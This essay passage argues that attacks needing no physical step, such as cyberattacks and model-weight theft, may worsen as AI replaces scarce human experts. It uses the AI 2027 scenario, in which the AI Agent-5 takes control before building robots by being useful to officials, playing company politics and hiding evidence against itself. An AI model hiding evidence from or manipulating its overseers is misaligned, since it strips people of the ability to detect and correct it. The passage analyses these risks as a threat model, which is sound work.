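An attacker needs no factory, laboratory or helper to steal data, encrypt a company's files, spread a worm or cut off power by opening breakers that are already connected to a network. How long these attacks take depends on computers and on the victims' mistakes. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years copy one of its models in under two hours.

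Attacks that need no physical step have so far done limited damage on a national scale. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that the main reason is a shortage of human experts, and expects AI to remove much of that shortage. If he is right, the most harmful of these attacks are still to come, and the time that factories and laboratories take would not protect against them.

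People in the scenario also lose control before Agent-5 has built any robots. It gains control by being useful to officials, playing company politics well and hiding evidence against itself, all of which it can do through a computer. Most of the construction comes afterwards. Inspectors watching for unusual factories would have raised the alarm in 2028, at least a few weeks too late. The test results that could have prevented the takeover were available in September 2027.
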